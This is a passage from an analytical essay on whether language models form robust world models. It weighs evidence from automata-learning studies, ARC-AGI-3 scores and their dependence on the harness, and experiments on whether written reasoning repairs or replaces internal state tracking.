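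A larger automaton is a harder problem, so the drop in success with more states doesn't show that an agent's picture of a small automaton is brittle. With two letters, there are about a million ways to connect and label four states and nearly 10²⁰ ways for nine, counting relabeled copies separately. Classic algorithms avoid searching all of these because people designed them for this problem and proved that they work. Few people would find a nine-state automaton by hand without such a method, and the study reports no human scores.

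The table also doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone, because the reasoning and non-reasoning systems are different models. But the gap is so large that reasoning probably contributed to it. A model without reasoning has to choose each question from what its activations make available in a single pass, much like the small test models. These results would support the fourth premise fairly well if it concerned only models used in this way, but most of the strongest current systems reason in writing.

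### Fast progress in unfamiliar environments

In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an agent enters unfamiliar interactive environments and has to work out from its own actions how they behave. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, found in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve every environment. The best language model scored 0.50 percent when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and sends its actions back. The Standard harness is the same for every provider, so this is the fair score to compare.

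Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score in the first edition of the foundation's paper, at 0.37 percent. It also did best in the automata study a few months ago, so that study's scores may already understate what the strongest agents can do.

This progress weakens any general claim that language models fail to adapt. If they relied only on heuristics that fit familiar situations, they should do badly in environments they have never seen, as they did half a year ago. Developers may have raised the scores by training their models on many similar environments, which would make the test more familiar than it looks. The achievement would then be narrower, but learning how to learn a certain kind of environment is still a form of adaptation.

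The scores don't show what the model represents internally. An agent that finishes an environment may have an accurate model of its rules, a few rules of thumb that were enough to reach the goal, or a page of written notes. The record the agent keeps seems to affect its score a great deal. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, it also scored 99.9 percent with another of the foundation's harnesses, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context. The model was the same, so the extra 37 points came from the software around it.

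ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent learns a new environment, so it also isn't quite a test of brittleness. An agent could learn an environment quickly and still be unable to answer a different question about it, just as a model trained on taxi rides can plan a route but fail when it has to take a detour.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning via Environment-Level Queries* (2026) tests agents in 43 interactive grid worlds, with three tasks in each. After exploring a world, an agent has to fill in hidden parts of a sequence, plan a series of actions, and recognize when the rules have changed. An agent that knew only how to reach one goal would have trouble with the other tasks, so high scores on all three would be better evidence of a reusable world model than success at a single goal. They still wouldn't show whether the world model is in the activations or in the agent's notes.

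### Whether written reasoning repairs a weak model or replaces it

A language model that writes out the whole chess board after every move may play legally even if its activations alone would have lost track of a knight. It might read the written board, represent the full position internally again and choose its move from that. Or it might look up only the squares it needs and never represent the whole position internally.

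Writing down the current state could plausibly repair a model's errors, because the Manhattan taxi model drove better when Beckmann and colleagues supplied its true position. Writing also lets a transformer do more computation. A model that writes down each board gets a new pass through all its layers for every move, while Othello-GPT has to work out the whole board in one pass.

It is just as plausible that the written board replaces the model's internal tracking, and accuracy can't distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers could test this by planting an error in the written board of an open-weight model and probing the activations afterward. If the model relies only on the text, it will follow the error. If it also tracks the board from the moves, its activations might still contain the true position, which would give it a chance of noticing the conflict.

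Language models can make mistakes when they keep track of a state in text. The pulley explanations included features that weren't in the diagrams, and the model that failed to reverse a relation made that error in its written steps. Reasoning models also predicted orbital forces poorly when the prompt didn't identify them as forces. These cases show that reasoning can introduce errors of its own, not that it is useless.

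*Bellman Language Models* (2026) separates knowledge of a world from decisions about it. The world is a simulation of a coding agent, with 46 reachable states and some variables hidden from the agent. A language model read a one-page description of the world and estimated the probability of each outcome of each move. Dynamic programming, a standard planning method, then turned these estimates into a table with one move for every state. Following this table took 29.94 minutes per task, the same as following a table computed from the true probabilities.

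When the language model chose the moves itself, it needed 32.96 minutes with quick judgments and 32.21 after reasoning, so reasoning closed only about a quarter of the gap between the model's time and the table's. The model chose the same move as the table in 54 percent of states without reasoning and 59 percent with it. Its stated picture of the world was good enough for near-ideal planning, but it was worse at using that picture to make decisions. Someone who saw only the decisions could have blamed the world model. The experiment is small, and the language model, Claude, both invented the world and made the decisions, which may have made the probabilities unusually easy to estimate.

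Tools can take over much more of the work of tracking state. In the automata study, the agents could only ask the two kinds of question. An agent that could also run code could implement L* and have the program track the states, and a chess agent could use an ordinary chess program to check whether moves are legal. The network's own record of the state would then matter much less, but the network would still have to translate the situation into something the program can use, which is the mapping from text to state in the definition of a world model.

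This translation can be brittle too. Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked language models to construct an automaton from a description of the words it should accept. The models answered every factual question about automata correctly and solved 84 to 90 percent of construction problems from public sources, but their accuracy fell sharply on new problems. Step-by-step reasoning and other prompting methods didn't remove the failures. Hints mostly corrected shallow errors, leaving automata that were still inconsistent as a whole. *Beyond Memorization* attributes the success on public problems mainly to memorized solutions. But some of the new problems combined several interacting constraints, so part of the drop may have come from greater difficulty.
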